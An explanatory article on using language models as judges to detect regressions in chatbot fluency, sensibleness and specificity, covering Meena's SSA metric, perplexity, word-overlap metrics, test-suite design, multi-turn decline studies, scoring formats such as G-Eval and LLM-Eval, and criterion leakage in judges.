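# Language models as judges of chatbot fluency and regressions, and what their scores cannot show

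## What fluency, sensibleness and specificity mean, and how a model came to rate them

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate or compare another model's outputs. Chatbot developers use such judges for routine quality control. Before releasing a new version, they have it reply to a set of test dialogues, which are short conversations or the openings of them, and the judge rates the replies. It commonly rates fluency (whether the reply is well-formed, readable language), sensibleness (whether it makes sense at that point in the conversation) and specificity (whether it is particular to that conversation or would suit almost any other). If the new version does worse than the old one on some quality, the developer has found a regression.

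Regressions in fluency reach users. In February 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 as a model that "feels more natural" to talk to and helps with writing. Users of the later GPT-5.2 complained that its prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" by comparison, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a developer town hall on 26 January 2026, "I think we just screwed that up," and explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Users had been complaining for weeks by then, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

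The evidence is user feedback and an executive's admission, which show that a model can improve at hard technical work while its ordinary prose gets worse. Without scores for the two models, we can't measure how large the drop was.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a user writes that her vegetarian sister is coming to dinner on Saturday, and asks what to cook. Here are four invented replies.

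| Reply | Fluent? | Sensible? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A chickpea curry would work, and you could make it on Friday so you're free when your sister arrives." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Roast chicken would be ideal, since your sister never eats vegetables." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "There are lots of good options. It really depends on what you like." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Chickpea curry is good for sister, she no eat meat, you cooking it Friday before she come." | No | Yes | Yes |

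The roast-chicken reply is in faultless English but contradicts what the user just said. The ungrammatical reply is probably the second most useful of the four, though it is the worst written. A single quality score for each reply would hide most of these differences.

Papers define fluency differently. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) defines it as correct grammar and word choice, including spelling. GPT-5.2's prose might well have met that definition, since the reported complaints were about readability, not grammar. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), a study of how model judges handle such terms, gives a wider definition. It also requires sentences to be free of repetition, follow common usage and have clear meanings, and it counts overly complex syntax as a fault. A developer who wants to catch prose that is "hard to read" needs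 something like the wider definition.

Researchers have long used these names loosely. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a count of 165 text-generation papers whose human evaluations used 204 names for 71 distinct criteria of quality. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020 and sorted their criteria by what they measured. It placed fluency in a group about the quality of the writing, sensibleness in one about the flow of the dialogue, and specificity in one about detail. Fluency was the second most popular criterion, after overall quality, but in nearly half the cases the papers used the name for grammar or naturalness.

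### Meena and its two questions

Google researchers introduced the pairing of sensibleness with specificity in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The paper presented Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on public social-media conversations to chat about any subject. To compare Meena with other chatbots, the researchers asked crowd workers up to two yes/no questions about each reply.

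Workers first judged whether the reply made sense in context. They had to say no if anything seemed off, such as a reply that was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. (Later users of the term often mean only that a reply fits its context and does not contradict what came before.) If they said yes, they then judged whether the reply was specific to the context. In the paper's example, a speaker says they love tennis. "That's nice" makes sense but could follow dozens of other remarks, while a reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is specific. Any reply that failed the first question also counted as not specific, so the roast-chicken suggestion above would have scored zero on both, even though it is specific in the ordinary sense.

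The question about specificity was necessary because a chatbot can do well on sensibleness by saying very little. To show this, the Google team built GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers rated 70% of its replies as sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a conversational model from Microsoft. They rated 39% of DialoGPT's replies as specific, and none of GenericBot's.

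The combined measure, the sensibleness and specificity average or SSA, is simple:

SSA = (percentage of replies labelled sensible + percentage labelled specific) / 2

GenericBot therefore gets (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%, and DialoGPT about 51%. Because only sensible replies can count as specific, the formula in effect gives each reply one point if it is sensible and specific, half a point if it is sensible but generic, and nothing if it makes no sense. People talking to each other scored 86%, with 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity. Meena scored 72% in its basic form and 79% after further tuning.

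The average is much less useful than its two parts for finding regressions. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, tied at an SSA of 56%, but Mitsuku's replies were more often sensible (72% against 68%) and Cleverbot's were more often specific (45% against 40%). A new version of a chatbot could likewise become less sensible and more specific without any change in its SSA.

The human labels were also fairly noisy. Workers agreed on 76% of sensibleness labels and 66% of specificity labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Adiwardana and colleagues considered this reasonable for subjective questions, given that five workers labelled each reply and only the totals mattered. We would not rely much on one worker's label for one reply.

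### Perplexity as a shortcut

The same paper offered a way to avoid most of the human labelling. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, and the perplexity over N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability of the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, for a model that predicts every token with certainty. The best Meena model had a perplexity of 10.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

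Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena and plotted SSA in free conversation against perplexity. A straight line fitted the points with an R² of 0.93, so perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions. The result was striking because other automatic measures at the time tracked human ratings badly.

However, all the points on that line were versions of one model with the same training data, and the paper leaves open whether the trend continues at lower perplexities. A bigger problem for regression testing is that the quality of replies can change while perplexity stays the same. Meena's rise from 72% to 79% came from changing how the system picked its reply from the network's predictions and adding a rule that removed repetitions, neither of which altered the network or its perplexity. If a developer broke those settings in the next release, perplexity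 would not show the damage, and a person or a model would still have to read the replies.

### Fluency, the older criterion

Meena's raters scored sensibleness and specificity, but not fluency as a separate item. The Google team settled on those two questions after pilot studies in which further questions added no information. Fluency ratings have a longer history, mainly in machine translation, where by 2007 evaluators were asking people to judge "the fluency of this translation". *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which proposes a scheme for rating explanations, reviewed this work and found that annotators almost never received a proper definition of fluency and had to rely on intuition.

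By the early 2020s fluency had also become less informative for ranking models. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) describes a Korean chatbot that telephones older people living alone. Crowd workers rated the fluency of dialogues from four sizes of language model on a scale of 1 to 5. Every size averaged 4.97 or 4.98, although the largest had over sixty times as many parameters as the smallest. In a separate test, the finished chatbot scored slightly below people on sensibleness (94.0% against 95.5%) and further below them on specificity (77.5% against 83.0%).

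In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. They found that the use of fluency in human evaluations of dialogue had declined sharply, which they think likely reflects how well modern models write. Using fluency less makes sense if the aim is to show that one model is better than another. It makes less clear sense for a developer watching for regressions, because a score near the maximum can still fall a long way.

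### From word counts to model judges

Developers wanted an automatic rater for years before language models could do the job. The early methods came from translation and summarisation and measured word overlap. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply, usually one written by a person, and penalises replies that are too short. This works tolerably when there are only a few right answers, but less well in open conversation, where there are a great many.

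Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of someone who suggests seeing a movie tonight. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A chatbot's reply that accepts and mentions a film about Turing is reasonable, but it gets a BLEU score of 0. They compared nine automatic metrics, some based on word overlap and some on similarity of word meanings, with human ratings. On casual Twitter conversations the best rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system there was no significant correlation. Ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the metrics' low correlations.

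*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) made a larger comparison, on 4,104 rated responses, and found even lower correlations between word overlap and human ratings. It also introduced ADEM, a neural network that predicts the score a person would give. ADEM did far better than word overlap, but it had to be trained on human ratings. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) argued, in substance, that the field lacked a method that judges the reply itself and its fit with the context, without measuring its distance from a human-written answer.

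People can rate a chatbot's replies, but this is expensive. One round of Meena's test on fixed conversations used five workers for each of 1,477 replies, which came to 7,385 assessments for a single version of one chatbot. A team that changes its chatbot every week is unlikely to pay for that each time.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, as the judge. They gave it a question and two chatbots' answers and had it pick the better one or call a tie. Besides this pairwise comparison, they tried direct scoring, in which the judge marks a single answer. Neither method needs a reference answer or special training, because the criteria are part of the instructions. Their test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions covering writing, role-play, mathematics, coding and other subjects.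 Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on the answers.

When ties were excluded, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with human votes 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result led people to accept models as judges. When ties were counted, the agreement rates for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

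The result is dated because OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4 and the answers came from chatbots far weaker than current ones. Zheng and colleagues also asked for an overall preference, not a rating of fluency, and they acknowledge combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure. GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time when one chatbot was much stronger than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were similar in strength. A regression test compares old and new versions of a chatbot, which will usually be similar in strength.

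Yang and colleagues found that under 1% of text-generation papers used LLM judges before 2023. By 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. Where such checks exist, agreement is much worse on narrow criteria like fluency than on overall quality.

A developer who uses a judge to look for regressions depends on several steps. Someone chooses the test dialogues and writes the judge's instructions. The judge returns scores, which may or may not match the ratings people would have given. The developer compares the two versions' scores and decides whether the difference is more than noise. The developer may then conclude only that fluency has not dropped, or make the much larger claim that the chatbot is ready for its users.

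## Choosing the short test dialogues

A comparison of two chatbot versions covers only the dialogues used to test them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The same holds for fluency, because a judge can't mark down a fault that no test dialogue brings out.

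### Where the dialogues come from

The simplest method is to fix the opening and have each version of the chatbot add one reply. For the user with the vegetarian sister, the opening might have three messages: she asks what to cook, the chatbot suggests chickpea curry, and she answers that her sister had curry last week. Because both versions reply to the same messages, a difference in scores comes from the versions, from randomness in how each one generates text, or from the judge. Fixed openings can reveal bad grammar, generic answers and replies that ignore what the user just said, such as one that suggests another curry.

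Prewritten openings can hide regressions because the version under test did not write the chatbot's half. If the new version has begun to give rambling or mistaken first answers, the opening replaces them with clear, correct ones, and the test doesn't show how the version copes with its own mistakes.

A developer can instead script only the user's messages and let each version of the chatbot write all its own replies. The replies diverge from the first turn, so the script eventually stops fitting. If the new version asks how many guests are coming and the next scripted line is "Thanks, and for dessert?", the exchange looks incoherent even though the chatbot did nothing wrong. Scripts work best when the user's next message depends little on the reply, as with a correction or a change of subject. Developers can also use them to check whether a chatbot contradicts its own earlier replies, which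 they can't do with a single reply to a fixed opening.

A simulated user avoids the mismatch because it is a second language model, instructed to play the user, that responds to whatever the chatbot writes. The developer keeps the simulator, its role and usually the first message the same across versions, but everything after the first reply can differ.

Simulated conversations also drift away from human ones. In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) took 480 situations in which people had chatted with four empathetic chatbots, and had an OpenAI model play the person, starting from the human's original first message. They then used a classifier to label the emotion or intent of each chatbot reply.

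| Share of labels that were "questioning" | With a human user | With the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' first reply | 53.0% | 52.9% |
| Second reply | 34.8% | 23.9% |
| Third reply | 27.7% | 14.3% |

The match in the first row is expected, because the chatbots were answering the same words. By the third reply, they were asking the simulated user about half as many questions as they had asked people. Comparing two versions on the same simulator is still fair, but it measures how they treat that simulator, and they may behave differently with real users.

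Some developers have a chatbot talk to itself, which needs no second model. Only the first message stays the same across versions, because the chatbot writes everything after it. A new version that writes duller replies also plays a duller user, and developers can't separate the two effects using the scores. Svikhnushina and Pu add that developers usually build a chatbot for one role, such as a sympathetic listener, and it may play the other role unrealistically. Self-chat can expose loops of repeated phrases, but it is poor evidence about how a chatbot treats people.

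Logs of real conversations contain problems that no developer would have thought to invent. However, two versions of a chatbot never have the same logged conversations. If the old version's logs come from October and the new version's from November, the users and their questions also differ. One remedy is to cut a logged conversation just before one of the chatbot's replies and have both versions write that reply. The log is then a fixed opening with realistic content, but it has the same weakness as other fixed openings.

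Logs are also the best guide to what the other tests should contain. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes running Anthropic's test-building software on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The software listed several likely failures, recommended one, and asked him to choose before he had read any of the conversations. He couldn't tell whether the recommended failure was real or worth the effort, and he argues that developers should read the data first.

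### A frozen regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of test dialogues that a developer runs on every version of a chatbot. Claude Code Docs' *Test plugins with evals* describes a format for testing add-ons to Anthropic's programming assistant. Each case has a realistic prompt and one or more pass/fail checks. A check can search the reply for a text pattern, test whether the assistant used a particular tool, or have a second model judge the reply against written criteria. Developers can compare the results with those from a run without the add-on, and block a release if the score is too low.

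Most of the suite should be exchanges of the kind users have every day. It should also include past failures, because a fault fixed in one release can return in another. Rare cases, such as a user who switches language halfway through or pastes in ten pages, have to be added deliberately because a random sample of logs will contain few of them.

Some cases should also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. MultiChallenge, a test of conversational ability from the company Scale, offers a useful list. According to Gupta and Siegel's *MultiChallenge Update*, it tests whether a model keeps to an early instruction, uses details the user mentioned before, avoids contradicting itself, and reliably edits successive versions of a text.

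The developer should report the groups separately. If 40 of the 300 dialogues in a suite are rare cases, and a new version's pass rate on those 40 falls from 95% to 75%, the regression is serious for the users concerned but lowers the overall pass rate by less than 3 points.

Keeping the suite frozen is hard because test cases can have faults. Gupta and Siegel revised about 54 MultiChallenge tasks to make them less ambiguous, switched to a judge model that agreed better with people, and then ranked the models again. A developer who repairs a suite likewise has to rerun the old version of the chatbot, because its earlier scores came from a different test.

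Each dialogue also needs several replies from each version. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a single reply may be unusually good or bad. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran every test ten times per model and measured the spread as

unreliability = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

on a scale from 0 to 100. When GPT-4o received a whole task in one message, its unreliability was 17.8. It fell to 2.8 when they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. In conversations of several turns the same remedy failed. Even with the chatbot and the simulated user both at zero, unreliability stayed around 30, because one different word early on can send the rest of the conversation elsewhere. A developer who tests at temperature zero may also be testing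 a setting that no user gets. How many dialogues and repeats are enough depends on the size of the drop that matters.

Finally, the suite has to run after any change that could affect the replies, including changes outside the model. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists new prompt templates, changes to the document retrieval system, and updates to the documents themselves, any of which can alter a chatbot's behaviour while the surrounding product's code stays the same. Changes to the software that runs the model can also affect replies. In August 2025, a faulty update to this software degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's replies for 56.5 hours, according to the company notice reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025). Users may have seen malformed responses, although the model had not changed.

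### Faults that passed the tests

That episode was part of a longer series of problems. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's replies worse. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reported that this affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second corrupted the choice of tokens on one type of chip, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English reply. The third, a compiler bug, sometimes made the system skip the most probable next token.

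A Thai greeting in an English answer is an obvious fluency fault. Yet Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to the company's postmortem, quoted in Willison (2025), *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic was describing its evaluations in general, not fluency judges. A stray word along the way doesn't affect the result of a test that checks only whether the finished program works, but a judge reading the reply for fluency would probably mark it down.

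A judge would still have needed to read a faulty reply to detect the fault. If 0.8% of replies are faulty, a run of 200 has about a one-in-five chance of containing none. A larger run won't help if the test uses servers without the fault. Anthropic has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters to its release process and promised to keep evaluating the live system.

Users noticed the faults, and their detailed accounts helped engineers isolate them, according to Anthropic's official incident report, *Model output quality* (2025). The company's privacy rules had made the search harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Any developer who wants to build tests from logs faces the same conflict between protecting users' privacy and reading their conversations.

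The second series of faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. One of them, introduced on 26 March, deleted Claude's old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, to make them cheaper to resume. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff.

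A judge that scores sensibleness could well detect forgetting and repetition. But this fault appeared only after an hour's wait, and test dialogues normally run without a break, so changing their topics or wording would not have exposed it.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The line asked for at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April. Here too, Anthropic does not specify what kind of evaluations it ran. The line had hurt code quality, and a fluency judge might even have preferred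 the shorter replies.

The remaining change, from 4 March, reduced how long Claude reasons by default. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off. Users objected, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had measured the drop in quality but misjudged how much it mattered.

### Decline over longer conversations

Laban and colleagues ran the largest study of what happens after the first reply. They took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. One problem asks when a boy will have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split form, a simulated user first asks only how long it will take before he is ready, then supplies the facts one message at a time. Fifteen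 models each attempted every task ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. When the models received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording does not explain the drop. Their best runs were only moderately worse in conversation, but unreliability more than doubled, with good and bad runs of the same task about 50 points apart.

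Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing details, offer a complete answer too early and then stick to it. In one experiment, the simulated user ended a split conversation by repeating everything it had said. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list as the first and only message. Since the final message held the same information both times, the earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong answers, must account for most of the difference. A fixed opening with a tidy chatbot turn removes this source of trouble.

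The design has some weaknesses, since GPT-4o-mini played the user and every conversation eventually supplied all the necessary facts. Manual checks found errors by the simulator or the other automatic parts in under 5% of the conversations inspected. The scoring was generous to conversations because it counted the best of several attempts, as Laban and colleagues note in the version they published in 2026. They believe real conversations would go worse, since real users misunderstand things and change their minds. That is plausible, but users who state the whole request at once would avoid the problem. Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no worse when a document arrived two sentences at a time, probably because each new piece left the earlier translation intact.

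Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. The cause is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. Their method for correcting this reduced the drop considerably. If they are right, changing the product around the model could cause or fix this kind of regression.

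*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) draws its medical conversations from real patients' questions, and a model judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5's lead shrank from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 by the third. A developer who compared two versions on first replies alone could misjudge the difference between them just as badly. But the scores may have fallen because patients' later questions are harder, whereas Laban and colleagues compared the same task in both forms.

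Judges can also create part of an apparent decline. *ToolTurns*, a November 2026 test of models that use software tools, scored models 2 to 16 points lower on the second follow-up request than on the opening one. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6%. But the judge was not given the tool results from earlier requests, so it could not always trace the source of a fact that a model reused. Nobody has established how much of the decline this explains.

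Not every strong model declines on every task. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can still use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. GPT-5 was right in all three states on 76 of 100 items, while Claude 4.5 Haiku and most open models declined more. A good score on single questions doesn't reliably predict whether a model will decline in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared ways of looking up documents before answering, and the method that did best on single questions declined the most in conversation.

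These studies measured whether answers were correct or well supported, and none of them scored fluency. They are relevant to sensibleness to the extent that a sensible reply has to account for what the user said earlier. Whether the prose itself gets worse in a long conversation is still an open question.

Much of the measured decline comes early in the conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when Laban and colleagues split instructions into two messages, and in *ToolTurns* every model's score fell most at the first follow-up. Test dialogues of two or three turns can therefore catch much of this decline, if each chatbot version writes its own earlier replies and the user's later messages change the right answer.

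Short dialogues cannot show a decline that appears only after a long history. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building web pages through conversation, the accumulated text can exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 passed most checks in the early turns, but their pass rates dropped sharply later, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up relatively well. Three-turn dialogues would not have shown that difference, or how a chatbot behaves under repeated pressure. In the medical tests of *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), larger models could keep a correct answer over many turns but had trouble continuing to decline to answer when the user kept suggesting wrong answers.

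## The judge's instructions and the scores it returns

Once a chatbot version has replied to a test dialogue, a program copies the dialogue and the reply into a prompt and sends it to the judge. For example, the new version might answer the user whose vegetarian sister had curry last week by suggesting a mushroom lasagne that she can assemble on Friday. To have this reply scored for fluency, the developer also includes in the prompt a role for the judge (such as checking a chatbot's replies), a definition of fluency, a scale and a form for the answer.

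The judge might return {"reason": "Both sentences are clear and natural.", "score": 5}. This is JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. The program stores each reply's score, then averages the scores for each version.

The instructions can be much shorter. In *Simple LLM Prompting is State-of-the-Art for Robust and Multilingual Dialogue Evaluation*, Mendonça, Pereira and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate replies using a two-sentence prompt. They named the quality to rate, asked for a score from 1 to 5 and told ChatGPT to write nothing else. Their program then searched the answer for a whole number. When they asked for one score for a whole dialogue, ChatGPT sometimes scored every reply in it, and they averaged those scores. Less often it continued the conversation instead of scoring it, so they prompted it again until it gave a score.

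If the judge also explains its score, searching its reply for a number can pick up the wrong one, such as the 4 in "the recipe for 4 people reads well". A fixed output format prevents most such mistakes, but a judge can still return a value that is not on the scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score school essays, partly on a scale from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. A rule set in advance changed a score of 100, which is halfway between 80 and 120, to 80.

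A developer needs similar rules and should also count the judge's answers that remain unusable. If the judge returns no usable score for the new version's worst replies, leaving those replies out will make that version look better than it is.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

The format of the verdict affects how small a drop the developer can see. Suppose a new version replies to 100 test dialogues exactly as well as the old one, except that 20 of its replies now contain one awkward phrase. A judge that noticed every awkward phrase and followed its instructions perfectly would return something like this:

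| Format | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the reply fluent?", yes or no | 100% yes | 100% yes |
| 1 to 5, where 4 allows small slips | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 0 to 100, with 5 points off for a slip | 100 | 99 |
| Pairwise comparison with ties | 0 losses, 80 ties | 20 losses, 80 ties |

A yes/no label changes only when a reply crosses the line between acceptable and unacceptable, so it misses a decline that leaves every reply barely acceptable. The developer can move the line by asking a stricter question, such as whether any sentence needs a second reading. The label works well for serious faults, such as Thai characters in an English answer, and its meaning is easy to explain.

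A scale from 1 to 5 can record smaller differences, but judges don't always record them. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) reports that one number, such as 3, often dominated the scores. Models also tended to return whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties. If the judge gives nearly every reply a 4, the awkward phrases in the example may not change the average.

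There is only weak evidence that a longer scale makes a judge's scores more accurate. In *LLM-Eval*, Lin and Chen (2023) had a judge score conversations from 0 to 5 with one decimal place, and again from 0 to 100. The two sets of scores followed human ratings about equally well.

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees both replies together, so it can prefer one even when it would have given both a 4. This makes the format attractive for regression tests, where most differences are small. The developer can summarise the verdicts as a win rate that counts each tie as half a win:

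win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

In the example, the new version's win rate is (0 + 40) / 100 = 40%, where 50% would mean the versions are equal. Developers usually run each pair in both orders, because the judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first.

A win rate does not measure how good either version is, since two unreadable replies can tie just as two excellent ones can. A slow decline can also go undetected if each release is only slightly worse than the last and the judge calls every pair a tie. It would help to compare the new version with a much older one occasionally, and to score each version directly as well.

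In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score two texts from 1 to 5 and then name a winner or a tie in the same call. The judge also classified each tie as between two good texts, two bad ones or two mixed ones. They calculated the win rate and the average difference between the paired scores. Their prompt told the judge not to give different scores for tiny differences that don't meaningfully affect fluency. That instruction suited a study of whether an intervention had damaged the writing, but in a regression test it could hide the drop that the developer is looking for.

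### G-Eval and LLM-Eval

Liu and colleagues proposed G-Eval to recover the small differences that whole-number scores lose. It uses direct scoring, one criterion at a time.

The developer writes a short introduction to the task and defines the criterion and its scale. The prompt ends with the words "Evaluation Steps:", and the model writes the steps. For judging the coherence of a news summary, the model wrote three steps: read the article and find its main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The developer then adds these same steps to the prompt for every text to be judged.

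Next comes the form. After the instructions, the source and the text under evaluation, the prompt ends with the name of the criterion and a colon, so that the model's next token should be the score. In place of the score the model happens to write, G-Eval uses the probability of each possible score:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

where sᵢ is a possible score and p(sᵢ) is the probability the model gives it. If the probabilities are 0.7 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, the result is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. Suppose the new version's reply to the same dialogue gets 0.8 for 4 and 0.2 for 5. Its score is 4.2, whereas a judge that wrote only its most likely number would have given both replies a 4.

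OpenAI did not supply token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times at temperature 1 and used the share of each answer to estimate its probability. Fourteen 4s and six 5s would again give 4.3. With 20 samples, the standard error of that figure is about 0.1 for a single reply, as large as the difference in the earlier example. Such errors largely average out over hundreds of replies.

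The weighting helped GPT-3.5 much more than GPT-4. On the fluency of news summaries, it raised GPT-3.5's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.42, while GPT-4's stayed at about 0.51. Removing the generated steps lowered GPT-4's correlation to 0.48. The generated steps are still worth reading before use. In the published prompt for judging how engaging a dialogue reply is, the last step includes giving a brief explanation, but the form below it is for scores only.

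LLM-Eval, from the same year, is designed to save calls. One prompt contains the conversation, the reply and a JSON template with a field for each quality, and the model fills in all the fields in one call. In Lin and Chen's example, one speaker warns against giving a cat too much cream, and the other answers that it only gets a little as a treat. The judge returns 3.0 for appropriateness, 2.5 for content, 4.0 for grammar and 2.0 for relevance. To score four criteria, LLM-Eval makes one call, while G-Eval makes four, or 80 if it has to estimate the probabilities from 20 samples per criterion.

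The models behind both methods are long out of date, but developers still use structured forms and have to choose between separate and combined calls. Separate calls are now the default when a judge has several criteria, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). Combined calls are also still used. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests both, and uses separate calls for its main results to avoid halo effects, in which a general impression influences every individual rating. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) judged short everyday dialogues with separate calls because this made the explanations easier to interpret and debugging simpler.

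### How one quality affects the score for another

A judge asked only about fluency may still mark a reply down for being false or irrelevant. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* measured this confusion between criteria by damaging good texts. The researchers made 18 altered copies of each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and table descriptions. Each alteration targeted one quality, for instance by misspelling words or contradicting the source. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the copies from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with one criterion per prompt.

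One text is about Josh, who wants to buy a tablet and hears from Brian that other brands are better than Apple. In an altered copy, Brian says that Apple is the best brand. The grammar is just as good as before, and human annotators agreed that changes of this kind shouldn't affect fluency. These are the average drops in GPT-3.5's fluency score:

| Alteration | Drop in fluency score |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 |
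| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 |
| Awkward use of the passive | 0.48 |
| Repetition | 0.20 |

A false fact lowered the fluency score more than wrong verb forms did. Repetition barely lowered it, although the definition in the prompt explicitly counted repetition as a fault. The human annotators also tended to overlook repetition. Language errors also lowered scores for content, with misspelled texts losing 1.22 points on a criterion that concerned only whether the text contradicted its source.

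GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing the faults it should have marked down, but worse at ignoring the faults it shouldn't have. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, and the same faults affected scores even when the researchers left the criterion blank. The researchers suggest that models have a default way of judging text, in which grammar and contradictions affect the score whatever the criterion is.

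In a regression test, leakage can raise false alarms and hide real drops in fluency. If a new version makes more factual mistakes but writes equally well, its fluency score may fall, and the developer will look for a fault in the writing. If the new version is more accurate but clumsier, the two effects may cancel out and leave the score unchanged. The texts in this experiment were not dialogues and the judges were models from 2023, so the size of the drops may not carry over to current judges of chatbot replies.

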